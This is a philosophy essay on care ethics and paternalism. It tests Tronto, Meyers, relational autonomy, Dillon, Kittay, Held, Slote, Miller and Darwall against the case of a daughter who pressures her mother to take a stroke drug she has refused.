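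Noddings could reply that colonial officials failed to take in the colonised people's view of things and projected their own. That seems right, but the distinction would not have stopped many of them. The colonised responded with protests and rebellions, and a ruler who already thinks of them as children can mistake a rebellion for a tantrum. Narayan doubts that any moral faculty, whether sympathy or Kantian reason, reliably frees individuals from a picture that their whole society shares. In her view, such pictures usually give way when the people they harm organise against them. Women and colonised peoples claimed the same capacities and rights as their rulers and described the supposed protection as force and exploitation.

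This gives Kantians little comfort, because Narayan points out that most liberal theorists of rights in the colonial period also supported empire. They saw no conflict between equal rights among themselves and fatherly duties to everyone else. Kant's exception for young children and the insane is harmless only if nobody can extend it to the people of a whole continent.

Narayan does not want to give up on care either. She suggests that justice sometimes makes care possible, and vice versa. In India, for example, many families gave daughters less food and medical attention than sons, apparently without intending to, and many girls died as a result. Narayan thinks those girls would get better care only if having a daughter came to mean something different. *Toward a Postcolonial Ethics of Care* (2020) reads her as an ally of care ethics who warns that caring relationships can become controlling.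 Her main demand is that care ethicists ask who defines a need.

### Tronto's four phases and her reply

The political theorist Tronto, in *Moral Boundaries* (1993), names paternalism as one of the standing dangers of care, because carers easily come to think they understand a dependent person's needs better than that person does. She divides care into four phases, each with its own way of failing.

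| Phase | What it requires | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Attentiveness: noticing a need | Nobody asks why Ana has stopped going to her workshop |
| Taking care of | Responsibility: seeing that someone meets the need | Her doctor and her daughter each leave the conversation to the other |
| Care-giving | Competence: doing the work well | The doctor explains the stroke figures so badly that she can't use them |
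| Care-receiving | Responsiveness: finding out how the person helped has taken it | Her daughter takes silence for agreement |

Tronto divides care into four phases, which lets her criticise people whom Noddings's account of the single carer tends to miss. The rich, for instance, often pay others to do the hands-on work and never find out how well it went, a habit she calls privileged irresponsibility.

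Responsiveness is her main reply to the danger of paternalism. It means considering the other person's position as that person describes it, and staying alert to the abuse that dependence makes possible. Bennett quotes Tronto's reason for including the fourth phase: even a carer who has identified the right need may cause new problems in meeting it, and the carer can learn this only from the other person's response. The daughter may be right that Ana needs protection from a stroke and still make her miserable with a message every morning.

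This improves on attention alone because it gives a sincere carer a way to discover her mistakes. Ana's request is a response to months of reminders, so a responsive daughter would have to take it seriously in all three versions. But in Tronto's scheme a response is evidence of how well the care is going, and someone still has to weigh it. In her later work Tronto allows that other people in the setting may also judge the care, and that the person who responds need not be the one who received it. That is sensible if the patient is unconscious. If Ana is awake and has said no, the Kantian thinks her answer should settle the matter. A responsive carer could instead treat it as the most important thing she has learned so far and go on deliberating.

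Tronto thinks that care needs just and democratic institutions as well as virtuous carers, and that people who receive care should help decide what counts as a need. Narayan agrees, and adds that no full account of human needs is possible until powerless people can take part in the argument. For Ana, this might mean a right to switch off the reminders herself, which would protect her even if her daughter had listened carefully but misunderstood her.

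## 1987 to 2005: autonomy as skills that other people help to form

A right to switch off the reminders would help Ana only if she could work out whether she wanted them. In version (c), she has stopped working this out and leaves such things to the assistant. From the late 1980s, several feminist philosophers studied how people acquire the ability to run their own lives, and concluded that people develop much of this ability with other people's help.

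### Why feminists distrusted autonomy, and why some kept it

Early feminist writers mostly distrusted autonomy because they associated it with the self-made man, who needs nobody, keeps his feelings out of his reasoning and recognises only the ties he has chosen. Keller (1997), in *Autonomy, Relationality, and Feminist Ethics*, recalls that the philosopher Seyla Benhabib singled out Thomas Hobbes's picture of men springing out of the earth like mushrooms, as if nobody had raised them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, women also could not claim the social and political advantages of autonomy if being a woman meant valuing relationships and being autonomous meant rejecting them.

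Feminists had complained that women lost control of their own lives by caring for others. In Keller's account, this happens as girls learn to depend on other people's approval and to adopt other people's goals at the expense of their own. Sandra Bartky observed that a woman in love with a man often takes on his whole view of the world. Some critics wanted to give up the concept of autonomy altogether, but the feminist complaint makes sense only if control over one's own life is worth having. The legal theorist Jennifer Nedelsky therefore proposed in 1989 that feminists keep the value of autonomy and reject the liberal version of it (quoted in Baumann's *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, 2008).

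Nedelsky asked what enables people to be autonomous, and answered that it is "not isolation, but relationships—with parents, teachers, friends, loved ones." Her model was raising children, who become able to run their own lives because adults feed them, teach them and gradually leave more to them. Mozziconacci (2019), in *L'éducation, un paradigme pour concevoir l'autonomie*, examines the stronger idea that if people remain vulnerable all their lives, then education, in the broad sense of growing with other people's help, never ends. That idea is attractive among friends but more worrying coming from a doctor or a government, because a person who is always being educated is always under a teacher's authority.

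### Meyers on the skills of self-government

The philosopher Diana Tietjens Meyers traces her interest in autonomy to a puzzle from a seminar on liberal feminism. If women want certain things only because they have an inferior position in society, then giving them those things goes along with the injustice, but ignoring their wishes is disrespectful. Ana's daughter faces the same choice in version (b), where Ana defers to her husband.

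Meyers's solution, in two essays of 1987 and the book *Self, Society, and Personal Choice* (1989), was to base autonomy on a set of coordinated skills, which she called autonomy competence. A person uses these skills to find out what she wants, decide who to be and act on it. Meyers called these tasks self-discovery, self-definition and self-direction. A man might discover that he envies his brother, decide that he doesn't want to be an envious person, and then manage to congratulate his brother on a promotion. Meyers thought there was no true self underneath a person's upbringing. On her account, the man's true self is whatever collection of traits develops as he keeps using these skills, and it can change.

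In a chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), Meyers lists seven groups of skills:

1. Introspection: noticing what one feels and wants, and judging how well one has understood it.
2. Communication: getting the benefit of other people's knowledge, advice and support.
3. Memory: recalling relevant experiences, including other people's and those in books.
4. Imagination: picturing what one could do and what sort of person one could become.
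5. Analysis and reasoning: comparing these possibilities.
6. Self-nurture: recovering from mistakes without losing confidence in oneself.
7. Volition: resisting pressure to conform, and sticking to one's values and goals.

Because communication is on the list, a person who asks for advice is exercising her autonomy.

In 1987 Meyers also described how someone might use such skills to make a moral choice, by asking herself what it would be like to have done this and whether she could bear to be the sort of person who does it. Ana could ask whether she could bear to be someone who gave up her workshop out of fear, or someone whose daughter had to nurse her after a stroke she might have avoided. Feelings such as pride and shame are part of her evidence, but she has to examine them. If Ana feels ashamed whenever she disagrees with her husband, she should ask whether that shame deserves any weight.

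This procedure doesn't require Ana to reach any particular answer. Philosophers call such theories procedural, and later argued about whether a good procedure is enough for autonomy. Meyers does require people to apply the skills to their own lives. She imagines a woman who brings creativity, good judgment and persistence to raising perfect children, but measures her success entirely by other people's standards and never considers whether this life suits her. In version (c), Ana may be in a similar position. She can imagine and compare twenty designs for a chair, but she no longer does this with her medicines.

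### Single decisions and whole lives

Meyers distinguishes episodic autonomy, the ability to decide well in a particular situation, from programmatic autonomy, the ability to decide the major questions of one's life. A young woman may choose sensibly between two suitors, two houses and two schools for her children without it ever occurring to her that she could stay single. Meyers thinks that an oppressive upbringing tends to damage programmatic autonomy but may leave episodic autonomy largely intact. People can also be autonomous in one area of life and not in another. In another chapter of the same volume, Catriona Mackenzie gives the example of someone who has a lot of control at work but is dominated at home.

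According to Meyers, parents teach the skills of autonomy by using them in front of their children, giving them chances to practise and often prompting them to do so. Children who grow up this way may never know how they make up their minds, just as people can cross a room without understanding how they keep their balance. But parents can train some skills and neglect others. Meyers thought that Western girls learned to be receptive to feelings, which helped them with self-discovery but left them weaker at self-definition and self-direction, and that boys tended to have the opposite problem. Many families won't fit this generalisation, but her theory needs only the claim that an upbringing can develop these skills unevenly.

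### How Ana might lose a skill and get it back

Adults can lose the skills as well. Suppose that in version (b) Ana married at 27. That first summer she suggested a week by the sea, and her husband pleasantly explained why the mountains were better value. The next year she suggested the sea again, and he sulked for an evening. After a few more summers she stopped suggesting anything. At first she lost only the habit of saying what she wanted. But picturing a week by the sea no longer made any difference, so she stopped doing that too, and thirty years later she couldn't say whether she liked the mountains. Her husband never forbade her anything. In her work, meanwhile, she still turned down commissions she didn't want and argued with timber merchants about prices.

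Then a new neighbour, Ruth, asks Ana where she would go if her husband had no opinion. Ana says that he would want the mountains. Ruth points out that this isn't what she asked, and waits. Ana has no answer that day. Some weeks later, a little embarrassed, she mentions a harbour she visited when she was nine, and they look up the trains. She goes for two nights and finds it cold and dull. The trip was still a success in Meyers's terms, because Ana remembered a place, imagined going there, acted on the idea and recovered from being wrong.

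It helped that Ruth didn't care where Ana went. If Ruth had longed for company at the seaside, Ana might have given in to her as she used to give in to her husband. Ana's daughter, who badly wants her mother to take the drug, would find it much harder to do what Ruth did.

### What a friend may not answer

Keller noticed a gap in Meyers's theory that conversations like Ruth's could fill. On that theory, a woman needs self-respect to judge what she could bear to do, and she gains self-respect by making such judgments. Someone who has very little self-respect and rarely makes such judgments seems to have no way to begin. Keller suggests that she begins by talking to a friend, who can suggest options she had overlooked and help her imagine how each would turn out. Keller calls this a dialogical model of autonomy because people carry out part of the process together.

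She also says that only Ana can notice her own shame or pride, examine it, and decide whether a course of action fits with her self-respect. A friend who settles these matters for her goes too far, because the friend is then claiming to know Ana's values and to speak for them. A daughter could apply this limit in the middle of a conversation. She may say that a stroke could leave her mother unable to hold a chisel, but not that her mother would never forgive herself.

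Keller wanted to show that care ethics needs carers to be autonomous too. Following Victoria Davion, she argues that carers must be able to ask whether they can support what the other person is doing and keep their own integrity. Her example, taken from Bartky, is the wife of the commandant of the Treblinka death camp. The wife hated what she knew of his work but looked after him throughout the war. Any carer who never asks which of her fears are her own faces a milder version of this problem.

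### Self-trust, self-respect and self-esteem

Someone may have all the skills on Meyers's list but not dare to use them. In *Autonomy, Vulnerability, Recognition, and Justice*, the philosophers Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth (2005) describe three attitudes to oneself that autonomy depends on, and argue that each depends on recognition from other people.

Self-trust is a willingness to take one's own feelings seriously as a guide to what one wants. Love and friendship sustain it, and abuse by someone close can destroy it. Self-respect is the sense of being entitled to decide and to give reasons that count. It is easier to keep when people have the same rights as everyone else. Self-esteem is the sense that one's way of life is worthwhile, and it depends partly on whether the surrounding culture values that way of life. If everyone Ana knows regards chair-making as an old woman's hobby, she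 may be embarrassed to weigh it against the risk of a stroke, however much it means to her.

When the daughter treats her mother's "no" as final, she accepts a limit on what she may do. If Anderson and Honneth are right, she also helps her mother stay confident enough to say it. If she repeatedly overrides her mother on small matters, her mother may stop giving clear answers.

### Relational autonomy: causes and constituents

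Philosophers were calling autonomy "relational" in the 1990s. Susan Sherwin, for example, published an essay called *A Relational Approach to Autonomy in Health Care* in 1998. "Relational autonomy" became the usual label after Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar edited a collection with that title in 2000. They used it as an umbrella term for theories that share the conviction that people are embedded in societies and form their identities within relationships that race, class, gender and ethnicity help to shape. Mackenzie and Stoljar examined five kinds of feminist criticism of autonomy and argued that none of them justified abandoning it. Relational autonomy still belongs to individuals, and Mackenzie insists that each person's rights and freedom limit what a group may ask of her.

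By 2008, as Baumann remarks, the shared conviction had become so common among philosophers that the label revealed little about anyone's view. The important disagreement was about how relationships contribute to autonomy. On causally relational views, they help to produce and sustain it, but autonomy itself consists in a person's skills and states of mind. On constitutively relational views, certain relationships or social conditions are part of what autonomy is. For comparison, a good teacher causes a pupil to become fluent in French, and the pupil stays fluent if the teacher dies, whereas having a spouse is part of what being married is.

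Causal and constitutive views can disagree about the same person. Suppose Ana, with all her skills intact, moves in with a relative who controls her money and decides when she may leave the house. A causal theorist such as John Christman could say that she is still autonomous, although she has less freedom and may lose some of her skills if this goes on. Marina Oshana, who defends a constitutive view, thinks autonomy requires actual power over the important matters in one's life, so she would say that Ana has already lost much of her autonomy. Oshana's view fits the common belief that a slave with a clear mind doesn't govern his own life. But Paul Benson, also writing in Veltman and Piper's volume, objects that it leaves too little room for people like the Iranian human rights lawyer Shirin Ebadi, who spoke and answered for her own decisions under grave injustice. Benson holds a weaker constitutive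 view. He thinks being autonomous includes regarding oneself as able to answer to others for what one does, which makes no sense without other people who might ask.

The disagreement affects what a carer may conclude. If relationships are only causes of autonomy, the daughter has no reason to doubt a refusal once she finds that Ana has the necessary skills. If they are constituents of autonomy, the marriage itself could be a reason for doubt, which is why Khader objects that such views invite paternalism. Humphries (2025) defends constitutive views against this objection in *Defending Relational Autonomy*.

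### Why standing back is not always respectful

These theories suggest a second answer to the Kantian charge. The early care ethicists had said that someone who overrides a person has not attended to her properly. Relational theorists can add that respect sometimes requires care. If people need others to become and remain able to decide, a helper who leaves someone alone may be neglecting the ability that respect is supposed to protect. Mackenzie uses the same idea to argue that a just society has a duty to build institutions that foster everyone's autonomy.

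The answer is convincing in some cases. Suppose Ana's doctor hands her a leaflet, says the decision is entirely hers and calls the next patient. He hasn't interfered with her, but she can't make an informed refusal if nobody has explained the risks in a way she can use. A Kantian could reply that helping people develop their skills is a duty of love, and that respect requires only restraint. That may be right about Ruth, who owed Ana nothing, but it seems wrong about the doctor, because explaining the risks is part of treating Ana as the person who decides.

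Helping people develop skills can also be a subtle way of pressuring them. Meyers discussed education programmes about female genital cutting that tried to strengthen women's introspection and imagination. One asked women to explore their feelings about their sexuality. Another encouraged them to imagine the grief of families whose daughters had died, and a third to imagine the lives of women in other cultures who shared their religion. These exercises leave the decision with the women, but the designers choose which feelings to bring up. Meyers accepted that a woman might reflect and still put tradition, or marriage and children, above bodily integrity. One test of whether such a programme supports her judgment is whether its organisers would accept that answer too.

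### Who decides once a person has the skills?

None of this shows who has the final say. Parents teach their children to talk, but that doesn't give them a right to decide what their grown children talk about. In version (a), where Ana has thought the matter through, even if she owes her good judgment to her mother, her teachers and a neighbour, and should be grateful to them, they have no say in whether she takes the drug. A Kantian can accept everything Nedelsky says about where autonomy comes from and still object to the reminders.

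Keller's limit on friends does not quite supply what is missing, because it forbids the daughter only to speak for Ana's values, and a paternalist needn't do that. The daughter could say that she knows her mother would rather have the workshop and doesn't want to talk her out of it, but that the reminders will continue because a stroke would be worse. She would be letting Ana reflect for herself and then ignoring what Ana decided. To object to this, a relational theorist needs the principle behind the Kantian charge, that a competent adult's decision about such a matter binds other people.

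Meyers thinks people are more or less autonomous depending on how well they have developed the skills. This raises another difficulty, because Ana's refusal either settles the matter or it doesn't. If people's authority to refuse help depended on their skill, those with the worst upbringings would have the least, though they have often had the most unwanted help already. Benson avoids this problem by separating a person's autonomy from her standing. A woman whose self-doubt has damaged her autonomy is still a moral equal who must answer for what she does, and nobody may exclude her from political life because of that damage. Benson is writing mainly about citizenship, but his point can naturally be extended to medical refusals.

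In version (c), then, Ana's weak habit of weighing things up gives her daughter a reason to offer help but no right to take over. Getting the habit back might take months, but Ana wants the reminders to stop today. Her daughter should stop them and offer to go through the decision with her. Ana may turn down that offer too. This holds unless Ana's skills have deteriorated so far that she resembles Carl, Groll's confused patient. Neither Meyers nor Keller says how far that would be, or who should judge it.

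## 1992 to 2007: attempts to make respect part of care

A care ethicist who objects to the reminders in version (a), where Ana has thought the matter through, apparently has to borrow the principle behind the Kantian charge. Between 1992 and 2007, several philosophers tried to show that care and respect are more closely connected than this suggests, but they disagreed about which of the two to redefine. Robin Dillon broadened respect to include care, Michael Slote explained respect in terms of empathy, and Sarah Clark Miller started from a Kantian duty and made room for care within it.

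### Respect for a particular person

In *Respect and Care*, Dillon (1992) argues that caring for someone is one way of respecting them. She understands respect as a way of perceiving and valuing something, and says it involves thought, feeling, motivation and action. Care involves all of these too, so she counts it as a kind of respect, one we owe to strangers as well as friends.

Dillon's "care respect" responds to someone as the particular individual she is, whereas Kantian respect responds to something all persons share, such as the capacity to set ends and act on reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003), Dillon describes care respect as cherishing something for its deep and perhaps unique value while seeing that it is fragile, and gives the example of an environmentalist's respect for nature.

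*Love and Respect as Moral Attitudes and Practices of Recognition* (Stonestreet, 2019) discusses a radio interview that shows why attention to particulars might matter. Jake Scott, a maths teacher, says that he and his students respect each other more once they have really talked. A student might explain that he goes by another name because he dislikes the father he was named after. Scott then knows only one small fact about the boy, but he can no longer see him as just another student. Likewise, if Ana's doctor stopped the reminders because the rules on consent required it, and was not curious about why she had given up the drug, most people would feel that he had shown her only limited respect.

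Luo (2021), in *Integrating Care and Respect*, objects that Dillon erases a real difference between care and respect. Care responds to something going badly for a person, whereas respect responds to something of value in her, such as her freedom or her merit. When Ronald Reagan was shot, his doctors and nurses cared for him because he couldn't look after himself, but they still called him "Mr. President". Luo makes the same complaint about Noddings, who treats the wish for respect as a form of the wish for care. Luo says that if respect were only a kind of care, nobody would have room to be left alone.

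Stonestreet thinks the gap is narrower, because respect forbids contempt, which is a way of keeping people at a distance. But she agrees that recognising someone as a person often means backing off.

A distinction in Dillon's encyclopedia entry matters more for Ana. An earlier philosopher, Stephen Hudson, had sorted respect into four kinds, and Dillon added care respect as a fifth. One of Hudson's kinds is directive respect, which means complying with a rule, a request or a claim of right. One either complies or doesn't, whereas cherishing comes in degrees, and a daughter can cherish her mother a great deal and still send the message about the pill. The Kantian is asking for directive respect. Dillon can ask for it too, since she added to Hudson's list rather than replacing it, but then Ana's protection comes from directive respect and not from care respect.

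### People who cannot claim anything

Eva Feder Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999) is largely about people who, unlike Ana, can't ask for what they want, such as Kittay's own daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities. Margaret Urban Walker explains that if only beings with rational wills have dignity, as Kantians hold, then a person without one seems to have no moral value of her own and to matter only because somebody happens to love her. Kittay instead bases equality on the fact that everyone is some mother's child and has survived only because someone did the work of looking after them.

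Kittay calls the people who do this work, paid or unpaid, dependency workers. In her account, a good dependency worker has a "transparent self", meaning that she looks past her own wants to see what the other person needs. Suppose a young woman who doesn't speak turns her head away whenever the radio is on. If her carer likes the radio but notices this and switches the radio off, she gives the young woman something close to what a person who can complain gets from being respected.

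A worker like this has little time or money to look after herself, so Kittay thinks other people must support her. Her model is the doula, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after the baby. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kittay wants public support for all caregivers on this principle, much as workers get compensation for injuries. Such a policy could even help Ana. Her daughter may be anxious partly because she would have to give up her job to nurse Ana after a stroke. If the daughter could count on paid help, she might find it easier to listen.

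The transparent self is a less reliable guide when the other person can speak. A daughter who has put aside everything she wants for herself will try to see what Ana needs, and may plausibly conclude that Ana needs to avoid a stroke. She then still has a loving motive for overriding her mother, even without any selfish ones. Koehn, in *Rethinking Feminist Ethics*, complains more generally that ethical theories based on care and empathy favour the caregiver's viewpoint over that of the person receiving care. She proposes a principled dialogue between them, modelled on Plato's *Crito*. The model is apt because Crito begs his friend Socrates to escape from prison and save his life, and Socrates makes him go through the reasons for staying.

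### Respect as one need among others

Virginia Held's *The Ethics of Care* (2006) offers more grounds for criticizing a caring relationship. Held calls care a value as well as a practice, meaning that it supplies a standard for judging how well the work of caring is going. She thinks people are partly formed by their relations with others and have intertwined interests. She therefore assesses the relation itself, and can call it bad even if nobody in it complains. A man may be content to run errands all day for a friend who exploits him, but Held could still call the friendship bad. She could say the same about Ana's marriage in version (b), where Ana defers to her husband, though it wouldn't follow that the daughter may step in.

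Randall (2018), in *Values in Good Caring Relations*, finds seven possible values of care in Held's book, but not respect: attentiveness, empathy, mutual concern, sensitivity, responsiveness, taking responsibility and trustworthiness. Daniel Engster had included respect in his theory in 2007, but only in a modest sense, as the presumption that people can understand and express their needs and are not lesser beings for having them. Randall argues that care ethicists don't need respect as a separate value. People need others not to degrade them, in their own eyes or anyone else's, and an attentive and responsive carer will notice this need and meet it.

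This fits respect neatly inside care, but it leaves something out. Suppose Ana's daughter stops the reminders as she promised, then asks a cousin to bring up strokes when he phones Ana on Sundays. Ana never finds out, and she likes the calls. Nobody thinks any less of Ana, so her daughter has respected her in Randall's sense, even though she has found a way round Ana's decision.

Randall thinks that a person who interferes in someone's life against her will is not showing mutual concern, but he doubts that this settles much about paternalism. For example, a parent who stops a child gorging on sweets hardly ruins their relationship. He recommends better communication and close attention to each case, and warns against expecting one right answer for all. A Kantian could agree about children but reply that there is a general answer for competent adults.

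Held can also appeal to justice. She thinks theories of justice and rights are limited rather than mistaken, because people will honour one another's rights only if they already care about one another to some extent. She also allows standards from outside care, such as fairness and equality. She could therefore say that Ana has a right to refuse and that a caring society teaches people to take such rights seriously. That would protect Ana, but it would do so by adding justice to care. Held also wants less legalistic thinking in ethics, so it is uncertain how much such a right would count between a mother and daughter.

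### Respect as empathy

Slote made the most ambitious attempt to make respect part of care in *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007). He argues that to respect someone is, roughly, to show appropriate empathic concern in dealing with them, and that children tend to develop autonomy when their parents treat them this way. This reverses the usual Kantian order, which starts with people's autonomy and concludes that we owe them respect.

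Slote's main example is parents who live through their children's successes. They are, if anything, too close to their children, and can't tell the children's wishes from their own. If a son says he wants to study music, his father tells him he doesn't really want that. Slote thinks the father's disrespect consists in his failure to take in what his son feels. He explains religious persecution in a similar way. Inquisitors said they were saving souls, but they made no effort to see matters as the heretics did, and they tortured people without shedding tears, which makes Slote doubt that they cared much about their victims' welfare.

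In *Empathy and Ethics*, Cottingham (2010) argues that this explanation puts the fault in the wrong place. An inquisitor wronged a heretic by suppressing his religion, whether or not he had tried to understand him. Respecting people means letting them pursue their projects even when we can't empathise with them at all. Tolerating what we find sympathetic is easy, so we show the virtue of tolerance when we have tried hard to understand and are still baffled or repelled. In *Reply to Noddings, Cottingham, Driver, and Baier* (2010), Slote answers that people overrate this kind of tolerance. He thinks it is more respectful to listen to people we disagree with and take in what they say.

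Slote is right that a daughter who leaves her mother alone and never asks about the workshop could do better. But his reply addresses people who tolerate others without listening to them, and the Kantian charge also concerns people who listen and then interfere. His examples of interference show what he would allow such people to do.

Slote allows a parent to take a frightened child to the doctor by force. The parent may feel the child's fear completely and be visibly upset, so he sees no disrespect. He also allows a woman to hide her father's toupee to keep him from going on a neo-Nazi march, though he concedes that hiding her father's false teeth might be going too far. She overrides an adult, but for the sake of Holocaust survivors who live near the route, so she isn't being paternalistic.

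The important case for Ana is the motorcyclist who loves to feel the wind in his hair. Slote admits that someone could empathise with him fully and still insist, for his own good, that he wear a helmet, so empathy alone doesn't rule out paternalism. Slote considers adding a condition that would exclude any intervention the person would never come to accept. A child will probably accept the visit to the doctor when she grows up, but a committed rider may always resent the helmet. Slote leaves open whether care ethicists should adopt this condition. He wonders whether a loving parent who had run out of arguments might still try to stop a grown son from riding without a helmet, and whether the parent's concern might make up for the son's resentment.

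A Kantian can't leave it open. If respect is empathic concern, the parent who understands the rider and forces the helmet on him has respected him, but a Kantian would say the parent has not. The extra condition wouldn't help much, because Ana's protection would depend on how forgiving she is, as it did with Noddings.

### A duty to support agency

In *A Kantian Ethic of Care?*, Miller (2005) thinks care ethicists have mostly assumed that people will care for one another and have seldom asked whether they must. Not asking suits those who would rather leave the work to others. She argues for a duty to care, based on Kant's duty of beneficence, in three steps.

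1. Everyone sometimes has what she calls constitutive needs. Someone else must meet these if the person is to develop, keep or regain her agency, which is the ability to set her own ends and act on them. Education is an example.
2. Anyone who adopted a policy of never helping others, and agreed never to receive help in return, would be choosing her own ruin.
3. So nobody can consistently be indifferent to other people's constitutive needs.

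Miller's idea of agency is broader than Kant's, since it includes emotional abilities and the ability to relate to other people. The duty she describes doesn't require affection, and it limits how much a carer must sacrifice. Many care ethicists will find this cold. A boy who learned that his mother had looked after him only out of duty would feel that he had missed something. Miller grants this, but replies, drawing on the Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman, that a mother can act out of love and still recognise a duty that will keep her caring for him when love wavers, for example after repeated tantrums.

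The duty is also explicitly nonpaternalistic. Carers should learn what ends people set for themselves and help advance them, rather than impose their own idea of what is best. But Miller asks carers to protect a person's agency as well as serve her ends, and these can conflict. A stroke could leave Ana unable to speak or plan, so her daughter might claim that overriding this one choice protects her mother's ability to make many others.

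Miller could reply that constitutive needs are those a person can't meet by herself, and Ana can swallow a pill without help. She could also reply that even when a need is constitutive, the carer must meet it in a way that preserves the person's dignity. Miller softens the rule by saying that carers should follow people's own ends "when at all possible", and she sets aside people who can't form or express any. That exception doesn't cover Ana, who states the same end as her own in all three versions. So Miller's account, like Kant's, protects Ana in version (a) but doesn't easily distinguish that version from the other two.

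### Which accounts protect Ana's decision

These accounts differ on the earlier test, which raises Ana's yearly risk of a stroke without the drug from 5 to 20 in 100. None of these philosophers discussed a case quite like hers, so the table gives the most natural reading of each account.

| Account | Reminders at the original risk | Reminders at the higher risk | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon | Discouraged | Harder to rule out | Ana's own values deserve understanding |
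| Kittay (1999) | Discouraged | Harder to rule out | The carer looks past her own wants |
| Held | Discouraged, and forbidden if Ana has a right to refuse | Forbidden only by such a right | Mutual concern, with justice alongside it |
| Slote | Left open | Easier to justify | Empathy, perhaps with later acceptance |
| Miller | Forbidden | Forbidden | Help must advance the ends Ana sets for herself |

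The accounts that build respect out of care give the daughter good reasons to hold back, but a serious enough danger could outweigh them. In Groll's terms, these accounts make Ana's will substantially decisive. Only Miller makes it structurally decisive, meaning it settles the matter, and she takes this from Kant. Dillon and Held could reach the same result by adding directive respect or a right to refuse.

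A care ethicist might reply that it is the Kantian result that needs defending. If the risk were 50 in 100, a daughter who kept quiet because the decision wasn't hers could seem more concerned with being correct than with her mother. Slote's question about the grown son on the motorcycle is persuasive for the same reason. Standing by can be hard for someone who loves the person, but a strong wish to intervene doesn't give anyone the authority to do so.

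Miller's account doesn't fully explain where that authority comes from either. Miller argues in three steps that nobody may be indifferent to other people's needs, but a daughter who messages her mother every morning isn't indifferent. To show that the daughter should stop, Miller has to add that Ana's own ends take priority over her daughter's view of what is good for her, and the argument about indifference doesn't establish this.

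## 2002 to 2024: Darwall on welfare, care and the authority to decide

Miller could not explain why Ana's own ends take priority over her daughter's view of what is good for her. The American philosopher Stephen Darwall offers an explanation that starts from a theory of welfare. He thinks that someone who cares about Ana may judge what is good for her very well, perhaps better than she does, but that this gives the carer no authority over her, because authority belongs to a relation between people other than care.

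### What is good for someone

In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Darwall (2002) proposes that what is good for a person is what one should want for her, for her own sake, insofar as one cares about her. He calls this the rational care theory of welfare. On this theory, a holiday would be good for a tired colleague if it would make sense for someone who cared about her, possibly the colleague herself, to want it for her.

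Darwall distinguishes wanting a person's good for her own sake from wanting it for itself. John Stuart Mill thought that people could come to want money for itself because they associate it with the things it buys. Darwall points out that we could come to want another person's good in the same way. A nurse who earned a bonus for every recovery might end up wanting recoveries as ends in themselves. If a patient died, he would be frustrated, but he wouldn't be sad for her. Someone who cared about her could be.

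The theory explains what it means for something to be good for a person, but not which things are good for her. Darwall's separate view on that, taken from Aristotle, is that the best life consists of activities in which a person appreciates things of real worth, such as music, beauty or her own children. If so, making chairs is probably close to the centre of Ana's welfare, and a daughter who cared about her could not dismiss the workshop as a hobby that gets in the way of her health. Darwall's carer is therefore much more sensible than a helper who thinks only about preventing strokes.

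### Why welfare is not whatever a person values

People often knowingly sacrifice their own good. Darwall mentions things he tries to provide for his children that may benefit them only decades after his death, too late to do him much good. If a person's good were whatever she valued most, she could knowingly sacrifice it only through weakness of will.

A depressed man may agree that an evening with friends would be better for him but see no reason to care, because he thinks he isn't worth caring about. A man who loathes himself may even treat a benefit to himself as a reason to avoid something. Both are mistaken, but neither contradicts himself, as he would if "good for me" just meant "what I have reason to want". Darwall concludes that a person's welfare does not by definition give him reasons. It gives him reasons because he is worth caring for, which the depressed man denies.

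Those reasons apply to everyone. To somebody who cares about the depressed man, his recovery seems good in itself, something anyone who can help has some reason to bring about. The reasons don't depend on my caring about him, because then they would lapse as soon as I lost interest in him. Philosophers call reasons that apply to everyone agent-neutral. An agent-relative reason essentially refers to the person who has it, like my reason to keep a promise because I made it.

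Kantians usually say that a person's value makes it wrong to lie to her for the sake of a better result, however good that result would be. Darwall extends this idea to welfare, saying that anyone's welfare matters because of the value she has as a person.

Darwall also distinguishes sympathy from empathy. Empathising with the depressed man means imagining how worthless he feels, while sympathising with him means seeing him as someone who matters a great deal. Slote used empathy to explain both care and respect, but Darwall thinks care calls for sympathy and respect calls for empathy, because a respectful person has to attend to how things look to the other person. This would explain why Slote had trouble with the motorcyclist who won't wear a helmet. A parent can share the motorcyclist's pleasure in the wind and still be moved mainly by sympathy, because he may crack his skull.

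### Is the theory circular?

Caring about someone seems to mean wanting what is good for her. If Darwall explains her good as what people should want when they care about her, his explanation seems circular.

Darwall replies that he doesn't need a definition of care. He takes it to be a natural psychological kind, a state that people can recognise and study before they can define it. According to Metapsychology's review, *Welfare and Rational Care* compares this to the word "water", which people used for what was in rivers and lakes long before chemists analysed it. Darwall's evidence is that care has its own role in explanations. We may say that a man wants his sister to recover because he cares about her, but never that he cares about her because he wants her to recover.

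Critics have pressed the point as a dilemma. If wanting someone to do well is part of what "care" means, the account is circular again. If it isn't, a man could care deeply about his sister without wanting her to be well. The comparison with water suggests a way out, though a doubtful one. Water must contain hydrogen, but people could use the word without knowing this. Perhaps caring must likewise involve wanting the person to do well, even though that isn't how we identify it. But people had to discover that water contains hydrogen, and it is hard to believe that anybody had to discover that people who care about their sisters want them to be well.

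A related objection is that Darwall reverses the order of explanation. According to the objection, Ana's daughter should want her to avoid a stroke because a stroke would be bad for her, but the rational care theory says a stroke is bad for Ana because of what her daughter should want. Darwall anticipates this objection by considering belief and truth. We ought to believe what is true, but nobody would define truth as what we ought to believe, so an objector can ask why we should define welfare by what we ought to want.

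Darwall answers that welfare, unlike truth, is itself a normative idea. Suppose a novelist happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies, when it has sold only 12. Two friends who know this, and agree about every other fact, can still disagree about whether the illusion is good for him. Darwall thinks they can only be disagreeing about what to want for him, for his sake. This argument is not conclusive, because whether one outcome is better than another is also a normative question, and yet people can have reason to choose an outcome because it is better. The friends could be disagreeing about what is good for the novelist, and each could then conclude from that what to want for him.

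The book prompted two sets of commentaries, which Darwall answered in *Reply to Feldman, Hurka, and Rosati* (2006) and *Reply to Griffin, Raz, and Wolf* (2006). In *Darwall on Welfare as Rational Care* (2006), James Griffin doubts Darwall's assumption that "welfare", "interest", "benefit" and Aristotle's *eudaimonia* all stand for one idea. The doubt is reasonable, since Darwall allows that even a species or a place would have a welfare if people could sensibly care about it for its own sake, and few people would say that a species has a happy life.

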